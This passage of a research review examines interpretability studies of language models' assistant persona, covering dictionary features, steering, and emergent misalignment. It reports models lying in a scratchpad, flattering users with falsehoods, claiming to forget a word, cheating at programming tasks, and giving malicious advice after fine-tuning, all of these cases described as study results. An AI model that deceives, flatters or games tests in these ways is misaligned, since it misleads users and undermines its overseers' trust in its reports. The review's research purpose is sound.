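| 1M/17167 | Quotation marks and reported speech | Unclear, since the weather question also calls for a spoken reply |
| 1M/468028 | Words such as "never" and "not" | The reply may be a denial |
| 1M/383983 | Employees doing a service job | An assistant does service work |
| 1M/579238 | Characters who realise they are fictional | The reply may discuss the speaker's own nature |

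Templeton and colleagues summarise the results as features for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment and ghosts or spirits. They conclude that Claude's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. The full list is less dramatic than this summary. The references to consciousness, moral agency and emotions seem to come mainly from a single feature, 1M/194792, which responds to statements that machines *lack* these qualities. The summary also leaves out more mundane features, such as those for negation, quotation marks and service work.

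The "I'm fine" feature is the one most likely to mislead, because a reader could take it as a sign that Claude is hiding unhappiness. "I'm fine" is the standard reply to "How are you doing?" whatever the speaker's mood, so a model that predicts text should have a feature for it. The feature's description covers both the phrase and insincere answers, and doesn't indicate which of them made the feature active here.

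The interpretation of these features also depends on where in the prompt the researchers measured activity. When searching for features, they typically used the last token. If they did so here, the features were active just before Claude replied, and some may relate more to the answer than to the question. First-person words, negation and the idea that machines lack emotions are nearly all that is needed to say "I don't have feelings." Templeton and colleagues similarly suggest that Claude might use features for emotions to tell a user that it has no emotions, or a feature for harmful AI to explain that its training has made it harmless.

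The weather question is a weak control. It removes features for the conversation format and for questions in general, but unlike the other questions, it contains no "you" and has nothing to do with feelings or minds. Some of the twelve features might have been just as active on "How is your mother feeling?" A question like that and one about another machine, such as "How does Alexa feel?", would have been better controls.

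The control also removes too much. A feature that represented Claude throughout every conversation would be active on the weather question too, so the researchers would have discarded it. The experiment can therefore show only what a question about Claude adds to an ordinary conversation, not everything that makes up the assistant persona.

### The appendix lists on self and dangerous AI

The paper's appendix has a list headed "Representations of Self" with six features, all from the dictionary of 34 million:

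- AI systems that can answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge premises and reject inappropriate requests (34M/19445844)
- The limitations of ChatGPT and other language models (34M/15323424)
- Code for prompting language models (34M/21254600)
- Normally inanimate objects that have desires, goals or sentience (34M/20423309)
- Inanimate objects that lack sentience or human abilities (34M/15571126)
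- Ghosts and spirits without bodies (34M/32218880)

None of the descriptions mentions Claude or Anthropic. The first follows, almost phrase by phrase, a sentence in OpenAI's November 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, which many websites later quoted. A feature listed as part of Claude's representation of itself may therefore have come largely from publicity for a competitor's product. Like the appendix's other headings, this one reflects how the researchers searched more than what the features represent. The last three features are not about language models and would presumably be active on fairy tales about talking furniture or haunted houses. Their subjects overlap with the self-question results, so the researchers may have found them with similar prompts.

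The list headed "Dangers of artificial intelligence" has eleven entries, also from the largest dictionary.

| Subject | Features |
|---|---|
| AI that harms people or escapes control | Uncontrollable AI as an existential threat (34M/10247019); intelligent machines that may cause harm (34M/5844164); AI that becomes sentient and revolts (34M/12525953); malicious, self-aware AI (34M/5968758) |
| How AI systems pursue goals or improve | Optimisation, agency and coherence (34M/6720578); pursuing a goal with disregard for human values (34M/8598170); recursive self-improvement (34M/18151534) |
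| Public discussion and popular culture | Warnings from prominent figures (34M/29401987); the principle that AI must not harm humans (34M/6913409); AI models inventing their own language (34M/15690992); *Universal Paperclips* (34M/10027251) |

*Universal Paperclips* is a computer game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips at any cost. Of the entries on this list, the paper gives snippets only for self-improvement, and in them people discuss the idea. One commenter doubts that an AI would need to write code to improve itself, because infant brains don't program. You would expect text like this in a large collection of forum comments, and none of it is about Claude.

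The eleven entries probably represent fewer than eleven distinct ideas, since the four in the top row are nearly the same idea with different emphases. Feature 1M/504281 in the smaller dictionary covers AI becoming self-aware, escaping control and threatening humanity. It may correspond to several features in the larger dictionary, much as the single San Francisco feature corresponds to eleven narrower ones.

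If so, the most alarming result of the self-question experiment could depend on the size of the dictionary. In the dictionary of 1 million features, "How do you feel?" activates a feature that combines machine self-awareness with a threat to humanity. In the larger dictionary, the question might activate only a feature for self-awareness, which would suggest that the threat appeared because the smaller dictionary had no separate feature for self-awareness. Templeton and colleagues warn that some results could change if the autoencoder grouped fine-grained concepts about AI differently. Running the same four questions through the larger dictionary would test this directly.

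### Three interpretations of the self-related features

The boldest interpretation is that Claude has a concept of itself. A feature for that concept should be active whenever the text is about Claude, whether it is "How do you feel?", a news report about Anthropic's models or the sentence "I am Claude." It should be inactive, or much weaker, for Alexa, ChatGPT and robots in films. None of the features described above appears to behave this way. This is only weak evidence that Claude lacks such a feature, because the survey was hand-picked and the dictionaries were made without any of Claude's conversations, so it could easily have been missed.

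A more modest interpretation is that Claude has general concepts of AI and applies them to whoever is speaking as the assistant. The best evidence for this is that the features for artificial beings were active even though none of the four questions mentions AI. People ask each other "How are you doing?" every day, so something in the model must have connected the speaker with AI. Claude's training as an assistant could easily have created this connection.

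The third possibility is that the prompt merely resembles text about AI. The label "Assistant:" followed by a question about feelings is much like the Alexa snippets, and this resemblance could activate the robot features without the model representing itself in any way. On this view, a base model with no assistant persona would show the same features. Templeton and colleagues say their method also works on the base version of Claude 3 Sonnet, but they don't report results for the self-questions on that version. Another test would be to replace "Assistant:" with "Nurse:". If the robot features disappeared, the label would be causing at least part of the effect.

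Resemblance to other text seems enough to explain the features for "I'm fine" and reported speech, and perhaps ghosts. For the features about androids and about machines that lack emotions, the more natural explanation is that the model applies general concepts. None of the twelve features requires a concept of Claude in particular to explain it.

Templeton and colleagues also caution that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals, and that features for consciousness or self-awareness do not imply that the model has either. They say it remains unclear how the model uses these features. One question they raise for later research is which features are active on the tokens that refer to Claude's identity. They suggest that such work might support, for example, the claim that Claude identifies with a wide range of fictional AIs, including violent ones to a trace degree,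 though their own experiment does not establish this.

### Dictionaries that include conversations

Google's Gemma models allow the comparison that is missing for Claude, because both the base and chat versions are public. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, made one dictionary for the middle layers of both versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web pages and chat conversations. The tool is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models together. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for each model:

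$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{c}^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{c}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training should leave its base direction with a length near zero. The researchers compare the two lengths with a score between 0 and 1:

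$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its chat and base directions are equally long, and 0.95 if its chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

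With the usual sparsity penalty, the crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, but about two-thirds of them were false. The penalty, which also causes shrinkage in ordinary autoencoders, can reduce a weak base direction to zero even when the base model represents the concept. In other cases, the crosscoder rebuilds the same concept in the base model from a different combination of features. A version that limits the number of active features, without penalising their strength, had only 134 chat-only features, and one of these failed the same check. The two models shared another 62,373 features about equally. On this measure, training Gemma as an assistant added or substantially changed only about one feature in 550.

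One of the 134, feature 2138, is active when a user asks about personal experiences, emotions or preferences, especially Gemma's own. Its activation peaks at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but at only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" This is a much tighter comparison than the one with Claude's weather question, because both questions are about fear and both are in Gemma's chat format. The topic of fear therefore can't explain most of the difference, though this is only one pair of examples.

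This difference between the base and chat models makes it less likely that questions about the model merely evoke related text. The base model had read many questions containing "you", yet the crosscoder barely uses feature 2138 to reconstruct that model's activations. The feature seems to depend on the role that chat training gives the model, in which "you" refers to the assistant. That alone does not make it a concept of Gemma, because it might simply detect questions that call for the reply "As an AI, I have no experiences." It would be useful to test whether the feature is equally active when one character in a story asks another when they were scared.

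Other chat-only features concern what a user wants or how the assistant should respond, and most of them relate more to an assistant's job than to its identity. Feature 14350 is active when the user states something false. Feature 70149 responds to requests for harmful instructions, and feature 20384 responds to statements based on stereotypes. Feature 20384 reaches an activation of 47.9 on a remark about disliking French people but stays at zero on a question about building a bomb. Minder and colleagues also found features for the limits of the model's knowledge, jokes and the reply length a user requests.

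About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A dictionary trained without these markers is likely to miss many such features. Minder and colleagues examined an earlier crosscoder for the same pair of models, which other researchers had trained with the older penalty and without Gemma's chat format. Of its 16,384 features, 265 (1.6%) appeared to be chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the same penalty. They think the missing markers and the earlier crosscoder's smaller dictionary may both contribute to the difference. Claude's dictionaries also lacked the conversation format, so they probably under-represent the assistant persona too.

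Even a dictionary made with conversations leaves a lot out. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with those of the base model. Restoring the chat version of everything the features captured closed 59% of the resulting gap in the model's predictions over whole replies, and 78% near the start of a reply. Restoring only what the features missed closed slightly more of the gap over whole replies. The model could therefore contain a representation of the assistant that has no entry in the catalogue.

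Refusal is a useful test of how much chat data changes a dictionary, because declining requests is typical assistant behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that base models already have the direction associated with refusal. As in chat models, their activations align closely with it on harmful instructions and hardly at all on harmless ones. Base models presumably use the direction to recognise harmful content, and chat training then links it to refusal. A "chat-only" feature is therefore not necessarily new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that has become active in different situations.

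In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers took base Gemma Scope dictionaries for five middle layers and trained them further on a large collection of chatbot conversations. The overall loss hardly changed, but the cosine between the refusal direction and the dictionary's reconstruction of it rose from 0.86 to 0.98. The squared cosine, which gives the share of the reconstruction that lies along the true direction, rose from 74% to 96%, a larger gain than the slight improvement the paper describes. Because the loss is averaged over all text, it can stay almost the same even when the dictionary gets much better at representing one behaviour of the assistant.

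Gemma Scope 2 has a chat dictionary for every base dictionary and is the best place to look for entries on the developer's name or the statement "I am an AI". McDougall and colleagues used Gemma's replies for the chat dictionaries, so any statements about identity in those replies are Gemma's own. This is an important advantage over Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, which used conversations containing replies from other chatbots. A crosscoder feature for "I was trained by…" could therefore reflect those chatbots' statements about their own developers.

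A label such as "Google" would not show that an entry is self-related, since any model trained on the web would have a feature for such a large company. One could compare the feature's activity on "I was trained by Google" when Gemma writes it in a reply and when a human employee says it about a training course. If the feature activated only on Gemma's reply, and the matching feature in the base dictionary activated in neither case, that would be good evidence of something specific to the assistant.

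A comparison like this may still understate the effect of chat training. Each chat dictionary started from a base dictionary, so the autoencoder already had features learned from ordinary text that it could use to describe the assistant. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier results that few features need replacing, but a dictionary trained from scratch on Gemma's conversations might divide up the assistant persona quite differently.

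## Experiments that amplify or suppress these features

Catalogue entries show which texts activate a feature, but not whether the feature affects what the model writes. Researchers test this by steering the feature, or by setting it to zero (ablation), and comparing the result with the usual output. Such experiments show that features for flattery, secrecy, sadness and assistants influence the output. Only some of the experiments address the harder question of whether these features have the same influence when nobody intervenes.

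### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by clamping, which holds one feature at a fixed value. They changed the middle layer's activations at every token, in four steps:

1. Run the activations **x** through the autoencoder to get the strength of each feature and the rebuilt activations.
2. Subtract the rebuilt activations from **x**. The difference is everything the dictionary failed to capture.
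3. Replace the strength of feature *i* with a chosen value *v*, and rebuild the activations with that one change.
4. Add the difference back, and let the remaining layers run on the result.

Everything except feature *i* cancels out, so the new activations are

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(v - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

When researchers amplify or suppress a feature, they need to add back the difference between the original activations and the dictionary's reconstruction, because a dictionary can leave up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Otherwise, the output would change even if they left every feature alone, and they couldn't tell which changes came from the feature.

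In the invented example of the weeping widow, the activations for "wept" were (3.1, 5.2, 2.0, 0.8), and the sadness feature had a strength of 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Suppose this feature never exceeds 8 on ordinary text. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum sets it to 40, which adds 35 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), or (21, 28, 0, 0). The new activations are (24.1, 33.2, 2.0, 0.8). Sadness now far outweighs the information that the sentence is about a woman and in the past tense, and the activation vector is more than six times as long as before.

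Templeton and colleagues typically saw interesting effects only when they steered a feature outside its normal range. They measured steering in multiples of the highest activation the feature reached on the dictionary's training text, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that large values are necessary because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, so a feature clamped alone has to make up for the rest.

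Setting a feature to 5 times its maximum makes it harder to draw conclusions about normal use, because it puts the model in a state that none of the dictionary's training text produced. Later layers may respond differently to 40 units of sadness than to 5. Adding 40 units of sadness also adds 4 units along any direction whose cosine with sadness is 0.1, which is almost as much as the original sadness activation on "wept". Some of the change in the output could therefore come from neighbouring features.

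Templeton and colleagues interpreted each feature from texts where it was active, then steered the model with it on prompts where it was inactive, and the effects matched their interpretations. Merely disrupting the model would not consistently produce effects that fit a feature's label, so this is good evidence that later layers use the direction to represent roughly what the label describes.

### Results for Claude 3 Sonnet

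| Feature | Value (multiple of maximum) | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge (34M/31164353) | 10 | Claimed to be the bridge |
| Sycophantic praise (1M/847723) | 5 | Lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy or discreetness (1M/268551) | 5 | Planned, in a scratchpad for thinking out loud, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
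| Inner conflict (1M/284095) | 2 | Revealed a word it had claimed to forget |
| Dialogue speakers / assistants (1M/80091) | −2 | Dropped the assistant persona and answered more like a human |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and hatred of itself |

The result for flattery is the easiest to interpret. Without steering, Claude corrected the user's mistake about the phrase, but with the feature clamped it gave a fawning and untruthful answer. The feature can therefore cause flattery as well as detect it. To show that it does so in ordinary use, researchers would have to collect unsteered replies in which Claude flatters users, check that the feature is active, and see whether the flattery disappears when they set the feature to zero.

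The secrecy result shows how much the effect of steering depends on the situation. Steering with the feature, which is not specifically about lying, made the model secretive. The model probably planned to deceive the user because the user was the only other party in the conversation, and so the obvious person to keep a secret from.

In the inner conflict experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so, although the word was still in the text it was reading. The inner conflict feature was active just before this answer. Clamping the feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it can't forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced an accurate answer.

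The feature was already active when Claude gave the false answer, so its ordinary level of activity did not make Claude honest. Raising it to twice its maximum may have strengthened a conflict about lying and tipped Claude towards the truth, or it may simply have favoured text in which somebody admits to a difficulty, such as "I have a problem: I can't actually do that." One prompt can't separate these explanations. Clamping the feature on prompts where Claude is already truthful would help. If Claude then confessed to difficulties it did not have, the feature would be producing confessions rather than honesty.

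Changes in how the model describes itself are even easier to overinterpret. In Anthropic's example, Claude normally answers a question about its physical form by saying that it is an AI model and has none. With the bridge feature amplified, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its physical form as the bridge itself. The feature responds to a landmark, and amplifying it made Claude mention the bridge in reply to almost any question, including the one about its form. A change in Claude's self-description when a feature is steered is therefore not evidence that the feature represents Claude.

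The same caution applies to the assistant feature, although its effect on the persona was more specific, since Claude did not start talking about an unrelated subject. The encoder never gives a feature a negative strength, so setting this one to −2 goes beyond switching it off and pushes the activations in the opposite direction, which might represent an ordinary human speaker. Clamping the feature to zero would test whether the persona depends on it.

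With the hatred feature amplified, Claude wrote that it was "clearly biased" and should be "eliminated from the internet". Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". A less dramatic explanation is that a feature for hatred might directly produce self-hatred as well as hatred of others. Another is that Claude had just written racist abuse, and its training would lead it to condemn such text whoever wrote it.

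### Which features produce an ordinary answer

Ablation avoids the problem of extreme values because zero is the normal value for most features on most tokens. Templeton and colleagues applied it to this incomplete text:

> John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels

For every possible next word, the model computes a score called a logit. The researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the logit for "sad" fell relative to the logit for "happy". The features for wanting to be alone (1M/22623) and for sadness (1M/781220) had the largest effects. John never says he is sad, so the sadness feature indicates that the model has begun to infer his mood by the middle layer. The solitude feature also had a large effect, so the later layers probably still use the content of his remark.

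Ablation is slow because the model has to run again for every feature at every position. Templeton and colleagues therefore also used a faster estimate called attribution. Let **g** be the gradient of the difference between the two logits, which measures how much that difference would change if each activation in the middle layer changed slightly. The attribution of feature *i* is

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

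The formula multiplies the feature's activation by how sensitive the answer is to the feature's direction. With invented numbers, a feature for the word "be" with an activation of 6 and a sensitivity of 0.01 would have an attribution of 0.06. A sadness feature with an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.5 would have an attribution of 1, so it would matter far more to the answer despite being a third as active.

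Across the prompt about John and another about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation. On the prompt about John, the most active features included those for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and for the word "alone". On the prompt about Bryant, where the model had to name the capital of the state he played in, the feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five most important to the answer but only the 70th most active.

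When the researchers asked Claude about itself, they chose features that were strongly active on questions such as "How do you feel?" but did not report what happened when they set those features to zero. The features for ghosts, entrapment and dangerous AI may therefore have had almost no effect on Claude's reply. Setting each feature to zero on that prompt and measuring how the probability of a reply such as "I don't have feelings" changes would show which of them mattered.

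Ablation can also understate a feature's importance. If two features carry much the same information, removing either one may change little because the other makes up for it. Templeton and colleagues also describe the Bryant prompt as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mostly concerned the words of the prompt or the answer, with no interesting steps in between. Still, the John experiment is better evidence about how the model normally uses its features than any of the clamping results, because the model gave its usual answer and the researchers found which features that answer depended on. It shows that Claude uses a representation of sadness to work out how another person feels, but it doesn't show whether Claude has feelings.

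### Comparison with simple steering vectors

Researchers can also steer a model without a dictionary. They average the model's activations on a few texts that involve a concept, subtract the average on texts that don't, and add a multiple of the resulting vector while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with steering by their features in seven cases, using one or two examples of each kind of text and tuning the multiple by hand.

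The simple vectors worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts (secrecy, sycophancy, errors in code, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the features steered the model usefully. A vector made from one or two examples also includes whatever else distinguishes those texts, such as their length or their characters. The autoencoder was trained on text in which the concept appears in many settings, so it can separate the concept from these incidental differences.

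The comparison is biased towards the features, however, because the researchers included only cases in which feature steering had already worked. A fair test would start with a list of concepts and try both methods on all of them. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that with more examples, simple vectors may work as well as features or better. They think a dictionary is useful mainly because it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

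### Persona features in GPT-4o

The clamping experiments made Claude behave strangely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) instead studied strange behaviour that had already been caused by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues had earlier shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

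To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers made a dictionary of 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. They then narrowed these down:

1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 with the largest average increase across nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
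3. For each of the 40, they found the strongest push that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, then chose the ten features with the greatest effect.

The pushes in the last step were at most 0.75 times the typical length of the activation vector. The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When a jailbreak is compared with a harmless prompt, the feature is more active on the jailbreak about 96% of the time. Of the other nine features, six concern sarcasm or something close to it, and three concern fiction and first-person narration. None of the ten is simply about insecure code or incorrect facts.

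Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. They think fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. In one experiment that directly supports this, steering the original model with the toxic persona feature made all the incorrect-advice datasets easier to predict and almost all the correct-advice datasets harder. Training rewards better predictions, so fine-tuning on incorrect advice would tend to strengthen this feature even if nothing in the examples calls for general malice.

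Steering the misaligned models away from these features also made them behave better. Together with the rise in activation after fine-tuning, this is much stronger evidence that models normally use these features than steering a well-behaved model to flatter someone. But the researchers subtracted the largest amount that kept the answers coherent, which may have pushed the feature well below zero, so the result doesn't show how much misalignment would remain if the feature were merely absent.

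Different features also caused different kinds of bad behaviour. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it state more falsehoods, while amplifying a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. In preliminary work on models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks, Wang and colleagues found a feature that is highly active when one character deceives another. Amplifying it made GPT-4o more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. A feature that responds to other people's lies can therefore also make the model mislead users.

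The search had advantages over an ordinary audit because the researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for, could measure it easily and were comparing two versions of a model that differed by a short period of training. They also chose the ten features by their effect on the same kind of behaviour they wanted to explain. When researchers test many directions, some will have large effects by chance or because any strong push in that layer disrupts the model. For this reason, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a comparison with matched random directions mandatory. It identifies persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it easier to argue that they are a cause of misalignment and not a by-product.

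Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the work to four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it reduced misaligned models' rates of such answers to nearly their original levels. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation but weakened those related to the assistant's identity. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the source of the harmful features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These results suggest that what a model learns from stories about people affects how it behaves as an assistant.

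### The assistant persona as a single direction

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a check on these results because it studies a single direction in the activations instead of a dictionary's separate features. It links the default persona of chat models to a direction that seems to represent the assistant's traits and the kinds of characters it draws on. Users can deliberately prompt a model away from the assistant end of this axis, and some natural conversations also cause it to drift away.

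The drift occurs without steering, so it is important evidence about normal use. It also makes the result for Claude's assistant feature more believable. Judging by its snippets, that feature might represent only labelled speakers, so its effect on the persona could have been a coincidence. But if chat models generally have a direction that separates the assistant from other characters, pushing Claude away from "assistant" could well make it sound more human.

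The axis for the assistant's character shows where the current speaker stands among the characters the model can produce. However, a model could have such an axis without representing itself as the system that produces those characters.

### Recognising a name

The best evidence for something like self-knowledge comes from a less personal subject: whether the model has any facts about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They then used the Gemma Scope dictionaries to look for features that separate the two groups. The score of feature *j* for known names is

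$$s_j = \frac{\text{known names on which } j \text{ is active}}{\text{all known names}} - \frac{\text{unknown names on which } j \text{ is active}}{\text{all unknown names}}$$

For features that detect unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four subjects, so a feature that scores 0.6 on all four subjects ranks above one that scores 0.9 on three and 0.2 on cities. The highest-ranked features came from the middle layers. The feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the one for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

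Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names for each subject. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The researchers also steered with ten random features at the same strength, a control that none of the Claude results in the table above included.

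The steering vectors were about twice as long as a typical activation vector, so the problem of extreme values applies here too. But the researchers also altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction, which is a much better test of whether the model normally uses it. Refusals fell sharply, so the direction seems to be part of the mechanism that produces "I don't know" responses.

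The researchers also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Certain heads carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, which would make the facts harder to retrieve. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

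It is unclear whether these features amount to self-knowledge. They track something about the model, since Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names by the model's own answers. But they may only detect how familiar a name is, without representing the model as the one who knows, just as a person can find a face unfamiliar without thinking about their own memory. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew a name, steering changed its preference between "yes" and "no" only slightly, so the connection between recognising a name and reporting that recognition seems weak. Ferrando and colleagues caution that their result does not imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

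They also looked for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the best feature for an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model could tell them apart about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that, for example, the cause of a fire is still under investigation. A general concept of missing information apparently also signals the model's own uncertainty, much as Claude's general concepts of AI may apply to itself. Like the direction for refusing harmful requests, the known-name and unknown-name features already exist in the base model, and chat training seems to have given them a new use.

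### Claims of conscious experience

The most contested steering experiment concerns whether a model says it is conscious. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Over 50 trials per model, Gemini 2.0 Flash described an experience in 66% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% and the other five models in all of them.

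Three control conditions replaced the instruction with a task about Roman history, a request for ideas about consciousness, or nothing at all. Six of the models then described an experience in at most 2% of trials. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, did so in 82% after the history task and in 100% with no instruction. Self-reference is therefore not necessary for such claims, at least in that model.

To test whether the claims were role-play, Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model, and a dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire. They selected features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-focus instruction, they asked the model whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly. They varied each feature from −0.6 to +0.6 on Goodfire's scale, with ten runs at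 each setting. If the claims were role-play, amplifying these features should have made the claims more common.

The opposite happened. Suppressing the six features that Berg and colleagues present made the model say yes nearly every time, and amplifying them made it say yes much less often. The difference is about eight standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. One interpretation is that the model's usual denials are the dishonest answers. Berg and colleagues do not consider the results direct evidence of consciousness, but they think the findings make the topic a scientific and ethical priority.

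Relying on the labels weakens the argument. A feature can respond to stories about liars and still have some other effect when researchers subtract it from the activations. For example, people accused of deception tend to deny things, so a deception feature might make "no" more likely. If so, suppressing it would also make the model answer "yes" more often to "Are you a program without any experiences?"

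The persona experiments suggest another explanation. Developers train most chat models to deny being conscious, so the denial is part of the assistant character. Suppressing features for playing a persona might weaken that character, just as setting Claude's assistant feature to −2 made its answers more human. A model that answers like a human will say it is conscious, because nearly everyone who wrote its training text was conscious. Berg and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and colleagues in which a large base model, with no assistant training, consistently agreed with the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness".

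The self-focus instruction may also have steered the answers towards the style of meditation writing. "Focus on any focus itself" sounds like guidance for meditation, and people who write about meditation often describe pure awareness. The request for ideas about consciousness is not a good control for this, because it calls for an essay rather than a description of the present moment. An instruction to write a meditation teacher's monologue about a candle flame would be a closer control, since it keeps the style but directs attention away from the model.

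Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, to test whether the features affect honesty in general. Higher scores with the features suppressed would support the claim that suppression makes the model more truthful on questions whose answers researchers can check. They would not settle the question about consciousness, because the model might have no accurate information about its own experience to report. When Claude revealed the word it had claimed to forget, the researchers could confirm the answer because they already knew the word, but nobody has a comparable way to check Llama's answer about its experience.

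## Controlled studies of emotion and personality features

Most of the catalogue entries and steering results described so far come from researchers who were looking for striking features. Other studies start with material that people have rated or labelled, such as words scored for pleasantness or accounts by people who named what they felt. These studies can therefore measure how well features track emotion in general, including where the features fail.

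*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionary features with human ratings of English and Chinese words. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) looks for the features that models rely on when they name a writer's emotion. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) uses features to change the personality expressed in a model's writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a dictionary, building a direction for each emotion from stories about it.

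| Study | Models | Dictionary and layers | Labelled material | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B | About 16,000 to 131,000 features; three layers per model | Word associations for 26 emotions; ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words | Correlation with human ratings; emotion in steered text |
| Shu and colleagues | Seven Gemma and Llama models, 2B to 12B | About 16,000 features (32,000 for Llama); all layers | 9,870 texts whose writers named their own emotion | Accuracy on six emotions; effect of ablation |
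| Courtis and Hu | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | About 33,000 features; layer 19 | 12,000 status updates that the model wrote to show high or low levels of a trait | Whether judges recognise the trait |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No dictionary; mostly a layer two-thirds of the way through | Stories that the model wrote about 171 emotions; human ratings for 45 of them | Correlation with human ratings; changes in behaviour |

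### Emotion features and human ratings of words

Wu and colleagues began with a large survey in which people saw a word and gave three others that it brought to mind. For each of 26 emotions, such as joy, boredom and nostalgia, they collected the words people linked with its name, about 290 per emotion in English. They ran these words through the model and kept up to ten whose active features most resembled those of the emotion's name. They counted every feature active on any of these words as part of that emotion, and the 26 sets of features together formed an "emotion space".

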